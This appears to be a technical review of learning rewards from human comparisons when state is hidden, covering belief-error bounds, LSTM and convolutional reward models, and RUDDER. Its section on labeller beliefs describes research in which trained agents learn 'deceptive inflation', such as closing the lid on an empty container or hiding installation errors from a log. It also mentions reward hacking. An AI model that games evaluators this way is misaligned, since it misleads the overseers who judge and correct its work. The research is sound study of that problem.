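The first term is sampling error, which falls as the number of comparisons $N$ grows. It also depends on the number of features $d$ and on $\rho$, which measures how sharply the comparisons distinguish one set of weights from another. The middle term comes from the average belief error $\varepsilon$, multiplied by the segment length $T$ and the largest feature size $B$. The last term comes from a constant $\zeta$ that keeps the analysis stable when the features vary too little, and $R$ is the largest size allowed for the weights.

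With the paper's choice of $\zeta$, the last two terms shrink roughly as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Halving them requires cutting the belief error to a quarter, and more comparisons don't shrink them. Long segments also weaken the guarantee, because $\rho$ falls exponentially with $T$.

### Testing the bound on synthetic data

Zolnouri and Cayci tested the stages separately, using only synthetic data. In the first experiment, they used POMDPs with 20 hidden states and compared the beliefs that the true model and a slightly altered one produced from the same histories. The gap between the beliefs rose at first and then levelled off. It was larger when $\alpha$ was larger, and grew roughly in proportion to the size of the alteration.

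The second experiment estimated POMDPs from recordings that omitted the hidden states. It used a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between inferring the hidden states and refitting the model. With 80,000 recordings per trial, the median error fell to about 42% of its starting value after 20 rounds, then levelled off. The five POMDPs had passed a screening for favourable conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would work on other POMDPs.

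The last experiment added belief errors of a chosen size, from 0.05 to 0.30, to the features without using the POMDP. The error in the reward weights fell as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 50,000. For a given number of comparisons, it was generally larger when the belief error was larger.

These results agree with the shape of the bound, but its numerical value is too loose to be useful. At the smallest belief error in this experiment, the full versions of the last two terms add up to about 8, while the limits on the weights and features already guarantee an error below 4.5.

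### What this implies for a network with memory

The reward analysis uses only the average error of the beliefs, so it doesn't matter how the learner computes them. Zolnouri and Cayci point out that any module that turns a history into an approximate belief can replace the explicit update if its error is known to be small. The memory vector of a recurrent network can be seen as such an approximate belief.

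This suggests training different parts of the reward model on different data. The memory can learn from plentiful unlabelled recordings, for instance by predicting the next observation, while the scarce comparisons are used mainly to train the head. If adding labels no longer improves the model, the memory may be what needs improvement.

The theorem does not show that a neural encoder trained on comparisons will learn accurate beliefs. It treats the belief model as fixed while the reward is fitted, but the encoder and head are usually trained together on the comparisons. The paper's extension to neural networks uses two-layer networks to represent the rules $P$ and $\Phi$, and an explicit update still computes the belief. The extension also requires a similar mixing condition and very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Neither the theorem nor the extension covers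 training an agent on the learned reward.

Another assumption is that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to the beliefs of a perfect observer, who knows the true rules but sees only the recorded observations. A labeller who can look into the container does not meet this assumption.

Suppose the reward is +5 for full and −5 for empty, and the alternative is a segment worth exactly 0. After "full, full", the expected reward is 4.41, so the model predicts that the labeller will prefer picking up the container 99% of the time. But a labeller who sees the contents almost always prefers picking it up when it is full and almost never when it is empty, so the overall rate is 94%. A network fitted to these labels would give a score of 2.67 instead of 4.41. With rewards of ±1, the two rates are 71% and 70%, so the distortion matters mainly when the rewards are large compared with the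 noise in people's choices.

### When the hidden state belongs to the labeller

Kausik and colleagues study the case where the environment is fully visible and only the labeller's internal state $u_t$, such as mood or confidence, is hidden. This state may depend on all earlier states, actions and internal states, and the reward at each step is $r(s_t, u_t, a_t)$.

The problem may be intractable in this general form. The paper therefore assumes that a fixed, unknown function turns the observed history into the internal state, and that both this function and the reward come from known classes. A recurrent network or transformer given the same history the labeller sees could represent such a function.

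The assumption fails when the labeller's mood has an outside cause, such as a bad night's sleep, because no encoder can infer that mood from the segment. A designer could add inputs that may be related to the mood, such as who the labeller was and how long they had been working. Without such inputs, the network has to average over moods.

The simplest alternative, treating the entire history as the state, is wasteful, as the paper's combination lock example shows. The lock has $H$ dials, and the learner hears a click at each dial only if every digit so far is correct. With ten dials and ten digits on each, there are ten billion full sequences.

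More generally, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of length $H$, treating the history as the state adds a term of order $(SA)^{\Omega(H)}$ to the amount of experience needed. The paper's algorithms replace this term, which is exponential in $H$, with one polynomial in $H$, $S$ and $A$. This is possible because the visible environment is Markovian, as in the key task, so what is learned about its dynamics under one history also applies under others.

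This saving does not make the reward easy to learn. A separate term in the guarantee measures how rich the classes of rewards and internal-state functions are, and it would be enormous if any function of the history were allowed. Choosing an architecture is one way to restrict these classes.

Kausik and colleagues prove guarantees exponentially better than earlier ones for some problems in which the internal state can be updated from its previous value, as in a recurrent network, and the labeller gives feedback during the episode as well as at the end. Asking people for judgments partway through a segment may therefore help more than enlarging the network.

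### Whether a best policy exists

When both the environment and the preferences can depend on the whole history, there may be no policy that is best in every situation. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that an optimal policy does exist if observations, actions and time steps are finite in number and the preferences meet two conditions. The preferences must rank every pair of probability distributions over trajectories, without cycles. And if distribution $B$ is at least as good as $A$, then a gamble between $B$ and any third distribution must be at least as good as the same gamble with $A$ in place of $B$. The optimal policy need not randomise, but it may have to use the full history.

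In their counterexample, which violates consistency, an agent can press a button at each of two steps, and a light turns green or red at random after the first. If it is certain that the agent did not press at the first step and the light then turned green, more presses are better. In every other case, fewer are better. At the start, the light's color is uncertain, so the best plan is never to press. But if the agent has not pressed and the light has turned green, pressing at the second step is better. So no policy is best both at the start and after the light turns green, even though the preferences rank all the options without cycles.

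An optimal policy may still need more memory than the agent has. Suppose that leaving the container alone is worth 0.5. The robot should then pick it up after "full, full", for an expected 0.88, and leave it after "empty, full", where picking it up is worth 0. A policy that uses only the last reading cannot do both. If leaving it is worth exactly 0, the last reading is enough for the policy, because picking the container up after "full" and leaving it after "empty" is never worse than the alternative, whatever the first reading was. A correct reward model still needs memory in that case. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, for preferences that meet their conditions, a policy with limited memory can be optimal exactly when, for every group of equally long histories it cannot distinguish, at least one action is optimal after all of them.

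### When the labeller could not see the fact

In one experiment, labellers watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the labellers approved because they believed it had grasped the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites this as an early example of the harm a labeller's mistaken beliefs can cause. A better encoder would not have fixed the problem, because even a network given the hand's exact position would have learned from those labels that hovering in front of the ball is good.

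Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens in general. They assume that the labeller sees observations $\vec o$, forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ about the full sequence of states $\vec s$, and compares segments by the return they expect under that belief:

$$P(\vec o \succ \vec o\,') = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot \mid \vec o)}[G] - \mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot \mid \vec o\,')}[G]\big).$$

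Here $G$ is the true return and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose each state determines its observation. Standard training, which treats the labels as if they reflected the true return, then learns how good each segment looks to the labeller, even with unlimited data.

If a labeller believes that 90% of closed containers are full, delivering a closed container looks worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ to them, whatever is inside, while delivering an open, empty one looks worth −1. An agent trained on this reward gains nothing by checking the contents, and it can increase its reward by closing the lid of an empty container before delivering it.

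Lang and colleagues call this kind of behaviour deceptive inflation. Compared with a truly optimal policy, the agent looks better to the labeller, and the labeller overestimates it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to stop the labeller from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues prove that if standard training produces a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best to the labeller, the trained policy must show at least one of these faults.

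Both faults appear in their example of an agent that installs software while a person judges it from a log. If the person is too quick to assume that a missing message means success, the agent learns to hide errors. In a variant where a missing message normally does mean success, a person who is too suspicious teaches the agent to fill the log with unwanted detail.

A designer who knows what the labeller believes can put that belief into the loss, using the formula above. Whether this recovers the true reward depends on the other segments in the data. If every lid is closed and the labeller thinks full and empty are equally likely, the labels determine only the average of the two rewards. Rewards of +1 for full and −1 for empty then fit as well as −1 for full and +1 for empty. But if some segments show open containers, their labels determine the separate rewards for full and empty. The model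 can apply these rewards to closed containers too, as long as the lid doesn't affect the reward.

In a small test with four versions of the software example and a simulated labeller, standard training failed every time. Training with a loss that included the labeller's belief found the optimal policy in three of the four. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the labels in that case did not fully determine the reward.

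People don't form beliefs over entire sequences of states, so Lang and Forré describe the labeller's belief by a few features. In one example, a person evaluates pieces of code by four features, one of which is a security vulnerability. If the person never notices a vulnerability, the ratings don't depend on how the person values it, and a reward model that favours vulnerable code can fit the ratings perfectly.

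When a person misses a flaw in code, a single example in which they notice a similar flaw can be enough to correct the rating. Suppose the person rates valid code with an unnoticed vulnerability at 1 and similar code with a noticed one at −4. A designer who knows which flaw went unnoticed can conclude that a vulnerability lowers the rating by 5 and that both pieces deserve −4. Without that knowledge, the reward model cannot distinguish the two pieces, and a least-squares fit gives both −1.5.

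The theory requires a good model of what the person noticed, which is rarely available. Lang and Forré suggest building one from large pretrained models, but they have not tested the idea. It is often simpler to show labellers more, by adding a second camera angle, the complete log or a view inside the container. If this is too expensive for every comparison, a designer can ask people to judge a sample of segments twice, first with the usual view and then with the fuller one. If the added facts consistently change their answers, the designer should fix the labels before working on the encoder.

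## Per-step networks and convolutional image blocks

In simulated robot tasks, the input to a per-step network often contains enough information because it includes speeds as well as positions. Labelling instructions can also reduce how much the reward depends on history. Christiano and colleagues asked people comparing Atari clips to judge only what happened in the clip, so a player on a later level or with more lives left did not count as better.

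A per-step network can follow some labelling instructions that appear to require memory. In one robot task, an arm had to stay close to a target, and labellers had to prefer a clip in which it stayed at a middle distance to one in which it was near for a while and far for a while. Suppose the distances are 0 and 10 in one two-step segment, and 5 and 5 in another. If the reward is minus the distance, both segments score −10. If it is minus the squared distance, they score −100 and −50, which matches the instruction. A per-step network can learn this squared penalty because the order of the distances makes no difference.

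### Perceptrons for robot states

For simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used a perceptron with two hidden layers of 64 units each. Its activation function, the leaky ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. If the state and action together contain 20 numbers, this network has about 5,600 parameters. Agents trained on the reward learned from 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The true rewards were easy to learn, though, because they were all second-degree polynomials of the input, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler model could have fitted them.

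Later work uses larger networks. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trained an ensemble of three reward models. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) followed PEBBLE's implementation, using three layers of 256 units and a final tanh function, which keeps each reward between −1 and 1. With 20 inputs, each network has about 137,000 parameters.

The tanh limits how much a brief event can count. It keeps each step's reward between −1 and 1, so if two segments differ in only one step's reward, their totals differ by at most 2 and the predicted preference cannot exceed 88%. This limit could matter for a momentary collision, but it hardly matters for a fall that leaves the robot on the ground for 20 steps.

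Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, still use three networks of this size, but only to correct a reward that exists beforehand:

$$r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'\big(s, a, r_0(s,a)\big).$$

The prior reward $r_0$ can be an engineer's rough formula, code written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. The networks learn the correction $r'$ from comparisons. In a button-pressing task, fine-tuning a reward learned from demonstrations left the success rate at 20%, while keeping that reward fixed and adding a correction raised it to 100%. Both terms depend only on the current state and action, so their sum is Markovian.

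### What a convolutional block does to an image

The Atari network of Christiano and colleagues took four consecutive images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and output one reward. The output sizes and parameter counts below assume that the filters stay within the image.

| Layer | Filter size | Stride | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 7 × 7 | 3 | 26 × 26 × 16 | 3,152 |
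| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 11 × 11 × 16 | 6,416 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 9 × 9 × 16 | 2,320 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 × 16 | 2,320 |
| Fully connected | – | – | 64 | 50,240 |
| Output | – | – | 1 | 65 |

Each filter in the first layer has 7 × 7 weights for each of the four images, 196 in all. The layer places the filter over the top left corner, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it, and adds up the products and an offset. It then moves the filter three pixels along (the stride) and repeats the calculation. Each of the 16 filters produces a map of 26 × 26 numbers that shows where its pattern occurs.

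The filters in the next layer take all 16 maps as input, so they can detect combinations of simpler patterns. By the fourth layer, each number depends on a patch of 43 × 43 pixels, about half the width of the screen. The strides shrink the maps without any pooling. A fully connected layer, in which every output has a weight for every input, turns the remaining 784 numbers into 64 features, and a weighted sum of those gives the reward.

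This design suits small preference datasets because each filter uses the same weights at every position in the image. A fully connected layer with as many outputs as the first convolution would need about 305 million weights instead of 3,136. Each training image also provides 676 positions from which to adjust each first-layer filter. But most of the network's parameters are in the fully connected layer, which does not share weights across positions, so the network still needs examples to learn how much a ball is worth in each part of the screen.

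With 64,513 parameters and 5,500 human comparisons per game, the network could easily have memorised its labels. Christiano and colleagues used several methods to prevent this:

- Batch normalisation rescales the values in each map to a standard mean and spread.
- Dropout, at a rate of 0.5, sets random values to zero during training, so the network can't rely on any single one.
- An L2 penalty discourages large weights. The researchers adjusted its strength to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

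They also blacked out the score on the screen, since otherwise the network could have learned to read it instead of judging the play.

### Stacked frames as a short memory

A single image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. With two images, one filter can detect whether the ball has moved right. Suppose a row of three pixels is 0 1 0 in the older image, where 1 marks the ball. In the newer image, the row is 0 0 1 if the ball has moved right and 1 0 0 if it has moved left. The filter is two pixels wide, with weights (1, 0) for the older image, (0, 1) for the newer one and an offset of −1. If the ball has moved right, the filter gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 over the last two pixels. If the ball has moved left or stayed still, its output is never above 0 at any position.

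The Atari agents received every fourth frame of the game, or 15 images per second. A stack of four images spans three intervals, or 0.2 seconds. This is long enough to show the ball's direction and speed, but too short to show whether the agent collected a key ten seconds ago, unless the game displays collected items on the screen.

A stack that covered ten seconds would need 150 images, or more than a million numbers per step. The filters also don't share weights across time as they do across the image, so the network would have to learn separately about a key collected three seconds ago and one collected four seconds ago. A hand-made flag for the key avoids both problems.

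A short stack is limited but convenient, because the policy can also take it as input. In these experiments, the policy received the same four images as the reward model, so the agent could see everything its reward depended on.

### What an ensemble adds

The members of an ensemble have the same architecture but start from different random weights, and they may also train on different samples of the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks, each on comparisons drawn at random with replacement, then rescaled and averaged their outputs. The members' predictions tend to be similar for behaviour that the labels cover well and to differ for other behaviour, which helps in choosing the next pairs to label.

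Suppose the three ensemble members give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the labeller prefers the first segment of one pair, and all give 0.5 for another pair. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the members disagree only about the first pair, and a label for it would show which member is wrong. The second pair may be a tie. Christiano and colleagues generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent the labellers those with the highest variance between the members' predictions.

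Choosing pairs by the variance of an ensemble's predictions misses useful comparisons when the reward depends on history. If two segments contain the same steps in a different order, every per-step network in the ensemble predicts exactly 50%, so the variance is zero and the pair is never chosen. Such pairs would show that the networks need memory, so the designer has to add them by hand.

Even when the reward is Markovian, the benefit of choosing pairs by disagreement varies by task. Christiano and colleagues found that this method performed worse than random choice on some tasks. Lee and colleagues found that it helped a four-legged robot learn to walk but gave no extra improvement on two simpler robots.

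Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested the method with 100 human comparisons per task in *Uni-RLHF*, which presents a labelling platform and a collection of crowdsourced datasets. On a hopping robot, the agent averaged 63 over three runs with disagreement and 43 with random choice. The paper also reports a gain in a maze task, but the random-choice score there is identical, including the standard deviation, to one reported elsewhere in the paper for a different training algorithm. This may be a copying error, so the hopping result is more reliable.

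### Human labels on five Atari games

*Uni-RLHF* also tests convolutional reward models on human labels. Crowd workers with no background in reinforcement learning made 2,000 comparisons per game between 40-step segments. Yuan, Hao and colleagues asked them to play each game for at least ten minutes beforehand. The reward model had three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters, and no final tanh because the researchers found tanh unstable on images. They then trained agents offline on recorded play, using the true reward, a reward model fitted to scripted labels, or one fitted to human labels. The table gives the mean game score and standard deviation over three runs.

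| Game | True reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Human labels gave higher average scores than scripted ones in every game, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the differences were much smaller than the spread between runs. In Breakout, human labels did far better than scripted ones but reached only 42% of the score achieved with the true reward. The paper nonetheless concludes that human labels consistently beat scripted ones and come close to the true reward.

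Yuan, Hao and colleagues suggest that people notice details of play that the game's points leave out. The earlier 2017 experiments on the racing game Enduro support this. Labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting agent beat one trained on the true reward. In Breakout, points come only when the ball breaks a brick, so a script may often record a tie when a person can see that one player is about to miss the ball. But on most games in the 2017 experiments, human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted ones or slightly worse.

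These results show that a convolutional reward model can learn a useful reward from 2,000 human comparisons. The Atari experiments included no history model, so they don't show whether memory would have helped.

### What a per-step reward makes easier

Per-step networks are small. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) reports parameter counts for complete training systems. Its method uses no separate reward network and has 278,537 parameters. The totals for the other systems are 348,426 with a per-step reward model, 508,746 with a recurrent one and 2,942,218 with a transformer. Subtracting 278,537 from each total leaves roughly 70,000 parameters for the per-step reward model, 230,000 for the recurrent one and 2.7 million for the transformer.

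Per-step networks also make scoring simpler, which matters most when the reward model keeps changing during training. *PEBBLE* recalculates the reward of all the agent's stored experience after every update to the reward model, because old rewards would mislead the agent. A per-step network can score the stored steps in any order and in large batches. The transformer reward model in *Uni-RLHF* also needs the preceding steps, up to 200 in the walking tasks. The difference matters less in offline training, where scoring happens only once.

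A per-step reward also fits the standard algorithms. These define the reward as a function $R(s,a)$, as Yu and colleagues do in their survey, and estimate one value for each state and action. If the reward depends on a key that the state leaves out, the same state and action can have two different rewards, and the algorithm learns a value in between. Hejna and Sadigh therefore call it theoretically inconsistent to combine a history-dependent reward model with such an algorithm.

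A designer can get extra training data by cutting labelled segments into shorter ones. Park and colleagues introduced this method for reward learning. For each labelled pair, they choose a random length, cut a stretch of that length from a random position in each segment, and keep the original label. The two stretches must be equally long because the model compares their summed rewards. A pair of 60-step segments yields 121 different pairs of 50-step stretches, but these overlap heavily, so they add far less information than 121 new labels would.

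Cropping too much from the segments may make the preference label wrong. Suppose the step rewards are 0, 0, 0, 5 in the preferred segment and 1, 1, 1, 1 in the other. The totals are 5 and 4, but without the last step they are 0 and 3. Park and colleagues intended the crops to shift or resize the segments only slightly. With 100 scripted comparisons on a walking task, cropping improved learning on its own and together with pseudo-labels, which the reward model assigns to unlabelled pairs when its predictions have high confidence. Cropping also worked better than adding noise to the states or rescaling them.

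Hejna and Sadigh consider cropping inapplicable to history-dependent reward models. For instance, if the agent collects a key and then enters the treasure zone, a crop may leave out the key, and training then raises the reward for entering the zone without one. Their method learns per-step rewards, and removing cropping from it lowered the average score on all four tasks reported in the main text, but only by 1 to 4 points, while the standard deviations between runs were 4 to 7. With cropping and careful tuning, their per-step baseline also did far better on many tasks than the one Kim and colleagues had reported.

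### Training an image encoder on a few hundred labels

Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, so 300 provide at most 300 bits. An image network trained from scratch has to use these to learn both what the objects on the screen look like and which events people prefer. If the preferred clips happen to have darker backgrounds, the network may learn to reward darkness. Christiano and colleagues used about eight times as many human labels for each Atari game as for each robot task, and still had more difficulty matching agents trained on the true reward.

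A few hundred labels can be enough when the scene is simple. Park and colleagues trained agents from images of simulated robots and came close to the true reward on a walking task with 200 scripted comparisons. Their method used cropping and pseudo-labels, and they suggest combining cropping with image augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images.

The alterations must preserve whatever the labels depend on. Shifting an image by a few pixels is usually harmless, but all the images in a stack must shift together, or the stack would show motion that never happened. Mirroring would reverse the meaning of a label if the robot is supposed to move right.

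Other information about the task can also make up for missing labels. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations to the comparisons on nine games, and their method beat an imitation-only baseline on seven. They also found cases of reward hacking, where the agent exploits errors in the reward model.

Another remedy is to train the encoder on other data, freeze it and fit only the head to the comparisons. With 64 frozen features and a linear head, 300 comparisons have to determine 64 weights instead of more than 64,000. The encoder can be trained on unlabelled recordings of the same task, or it can be a vision model pretrained on other images. Freezing helps only if the features retain the information people use to judge. For example, an encoder trained to reproduce whole Pong images may leave out the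 ball because the ball covers so few pixels.

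## Recurrent encoders

A stack of four frames covers a fifth of a second, and a hand-made flag helps only if the designer knows which event to flag. A recurrent network can learn from the preference labels what to remember and for how long. It performs the reward model's aggregation step by combining the current features $x_t$ with a memory vector from the previous step.

The simplest recurrent network computes

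$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1}),$$

where $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights. It rewrites its whole memory at every step, which makes it hard to train. Suppose an agent collects a key at step 10 and reaches the treasure at step 60. To learn that the key mattered, the network needs a gradient that passes back through 50 updates. If each update multiplies the gradient by 0.9, only 0.5% of it arrives. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows more than a hundredfold. The LSTM largely avoids this problem because it can leave its memory alone.

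### What each gate does

An LSTM has two vectors: a cell $m_t$, which stores information, and an output $h_t$, which passes it on. *LSTM* (2015), a study of LSTM variants, gives the standard form:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \qquad f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f),$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o), \qquad z_t = \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z),$$

$$m_t = f_t \odot m_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(m_t).$$

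Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. The vector $z_t$ contains the new information, and the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters the cell. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the cell's old content stays, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell's content the rest of the network can use.

In the key task, treasure pays only after the agent has visited the key zone, so a single cell is enough. It has to store one bit, write it in the key zone, keep it on the way to the treasure, and read it in the treasure zone:

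| Situation | Input gate | Forget gate | Output gate | Cell | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the way, no key yet | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the key zone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| On the way, with the key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| In the treasure zone, with the key | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| In the treasure zone, without it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The head then only has to multiply the output by 1.3 to give a reward of 1.

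Gates never quite reach 0 or 1, so the cell loses some of its content at every step. With the forget gate at 0.993, the cell keeps 71% of its content after 50 steps, but at 0.9 it keeps only 0.5%. The gradient that flows back along the cell shrinks by the same factors. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that this connection had a fixed weight of one in the original LSTM, so the gradient could cross many steps unchanged. Forget gates were added later, and in a new network where they start near 0.5, only about a millionth of the gradient remains after 20 steps. Starting the forget gate with a positive offset $b_f$ reduces this loss, and an offset of 5 gives the 0.993 above.

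The forget gate closes in the key zone so that the cell remains at 1 however long the agent stays there. *Depth-Gated LSTM* (2015) builds this in by setting $f_t = 1 - i_t$, so the cell discards old content to the same extent that it adds new content. Other tasks need both gates open at once, such as timing, where the cell keeps its old value and adds a fixed amount at every step.

A cell that adds up evidence can represent an exact belief. Suppose the sensor for the closed container is right 80% of the time, and the reward is +1 for picking the container up full and −1 for picking it up empty. Each "full" reading adds 0.693 to the cell, and each "empty" reading subtracts 0.693. After two "full" readings the cell holds 1.386, and $\tanh(1.386)$ is 0.88, the correct expected reward. After one reading of each kind, the cell is back at 0. If someone may have changed the contents between readings,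 a forget gate slightly below 1 gradually reduces the influence of old readings.

The gates also depend on the previous output, through the matrices $U$. This lets a cell reverse a stored bit, for example when pressing a switch turns a light on or off. If the gates depended only on the current input, the cell could keep, shrink or overwrite the bit but not reverse it, because the forget gate is never negative. When $z_t$ also depends on the previous output, it can be positive if the light was off and negative if it was on. However, if the output gate is closed, the other gates receive no information about the cell at the next step. Some LSTMs therefore have extra "peephole" weights that connect the gates directly to the cell.

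### Dividing a return among the steps

Before recurrent networks learned rewards from human judgments, researchers used an LSTM to divide a known return among the steps of an episode. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2019), in *RUDDER*, studied tasks in which the reward arrives long after the action that earned it. An agent then learns slowly because it has to find that action among many irrelevant ones. Their method trains an LSTM to predict the return of the whole episode at every step. The new reward at each step is the change in the prediction:

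$$\tilde r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}.$$

Suppose the LSTM predicts a return of 4 at the start of the key task. The prediction rises to 20 when the agent collects the key and to 35 when it reaches the treasure with plenty of time left. The agent gets the change in prediction as its reward at each step, which is 4 at the first step, 16 for the key and 15 for reaching the treasure. These rewards add up to 35, whatever the LSTM predicted in between. If the actual return is 37, a final correction of 2 brings the total to 37. Every episode therefore keeps its original return, and the optimal policies stay the same.

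If the state showed whether the agent had the key, the LSTM could predict the return without remembering that the agent took it. The prediction would then depend on later states, and the step on which the agent took the key might get no credit. The long version of the paper, *RUDDER* (2018), explains how to prevent this by giving the LSTM the differences between consecutive states. The bit for the key changes only on the step where the agent takes it, so the network has to store that event.

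An ordinary network that scores each state separately could predict the return, but its errors would vary from state to state, and each change would look like a reward. An LSTM carries most of its information over from the previous step, so its prediction hardly changes when it stores nothing new. Its consecutive errors therefore tend to be similar and cancel in the difference between consecutive predictions.

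Across 52 Atari games, adding the method made the agent learn faster on 32 and finish with a higher score on 29. The gains were much larger on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose for their long delays. In Bowling, where about 200 frames pass between the first relevant action and the reward, the average score rose from 56 to 192. The LSTM was trained on 500-frame chunks, and the paper acknowledges that it struggles with extremely long sequences and can produce spurious rewards.

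A learned memory can also be slower than other methods at finding the decisive step. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) compared RUDDER with a method that counts how often each part of the state changes after each action, then uses a statistical test to find the parts that the agent controls. In a task where the first decision determined a return 50 steps later, the counting method needed 1,532 episodes on average, while RUDDER, with a 16-unit LSTM, needed 3,327. The counting method relies on a small, fully visible state, which designers of history-dependent reward models usually don't have.

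RUDDER starts from the environment's reward and may move it to an earlier step, whereas a reward model has to learn what the labeller values. In both cases, a network has to learn values for single steps from a judgment of the whole trajectory.

### Bags with one label each

Early and colleagues recognised this structure as multiple instance learning, in which each training example is a bag of items and only the bag has a label. A trajectory is a bag of steps, and its label is its return. Their bags are ordered, and earlier items can affect the value of later ones. The network learns by minimising the squared error in the return,

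$$\sum_i \Big(G_i - \sum_t r_{i,t}\Big)^2,$$

where $G_i$ is the label of trajectory $i$ and $r_{i,t}$ is the predicted reward at step $t$. They chose LSTMs because an LSTM carries a hidden state forward in time, like the history-dependent reward they wanted to recover. They considered transformers an unnatural fit for the same reason.

They compared three LSTM designs, here called the return LSTM, the reward LSTM and the skip LSTM. All three add a memory to the per-step baseline's feature extractor and head.

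The **return LSTM**, an existing design, reads the whole trajectory, and its head predicts the return from the final memory. To get rewards from it, Early and colleagues applied the head to the memory after every step and took differences, $r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$, as in RUDDER. But the loss depends only on the last of these predictions. If the true rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the network could predict partial returns of 3, −4, 9 and 2. The final value is correct, so the loss is zero, but the computed rewards are 3, −7, 13 and −7.

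RUDDER limits this problem by training the prediction at every step towards the final return. Doing the same here would produce a reward that differs from the labeller's, because the prediction would jump when the agent collects the key, even though the labeller gives no reward for collecting it.

The **reward LSTM** uses the head's output as the reward at each step and sums these rewards to predict the return, so every reward affects the loss. The memory also receives a gradient directly from every step, so the network can learn about the key from a step in the treasure zone without relying on a gradient from the end of the episode.

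The remaining problem is that the head receives only the LSTM's output, which has to encode both the past and the present. In the key task, an output gate that opens in the treasure zone can do this, but a reward that depends on both the agent's exact position and the time is harder to represent. Early and colleagues gave the LSTM a memory of only two numbers, which would have to encode everything the head needs about the past and the present.

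The **skip LSTM** concatenates the current step's features with the LSTM's output and passes both to the head. In the smaller tasks, the head receives 32 features of the current step and two numbers from the LSTM's memory. Because the head receives the current features directly, the memory can mainly store information about earlier steps.

### Five tasks and their errors

Four of the tasks take place on a square plane, and the network's only input is the agent's position. Each episode lasts 100 steps. In the Timer task, the reward in the treasure zone changes sign after 50 steps, while in the Key task the zone gives a reward only if the agent has the key. In the Moving task, the treasure zone moves from side to side at a constant speed. In the Charger task, each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to a charge level, up to a maximum of 1, and each step in the treasure zone then gives a reward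 equal to that level.

The fifth task modifies Lunar Lander, a standard test in which an agent controls a spacecraft with two engines. The agent has to spend 50 steps on the landing pad, then take off and hover until step 500. The network receives the craft's position, speed and contact with the ground, but not how long the craft has been on the pad.

A program labelled each trajectory with its return under the true reward, because experiments with people are costly. For each of the four smaller tasks, Early and colleagues generated trajectories with random actions and kept 5,000 that covered a wide range of outcomes. In the Key dataset, at most a quarter of the trajectories missed the key. Random actions rarely produce a landing followed by a hover, so the 9,762 Lunar Lander trajectories came from agents that were being trained on the true reward. Such agents would not exist yet in a real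 application.

The first table gives the mean squared error in the return on held-out trajectories:

| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step network | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Return LSTM | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
| Reward LSTM | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
| Skip LSTM | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |

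The second gives the mean squared error in the reward at single steps, with the Lunar Lander figures in units of $10^{-5}$:

| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step network | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.484 |
| Return LSTM | 101.8 | 3.033 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
| Reward LSTM | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.336 |
| Skip LSTM | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.365 |

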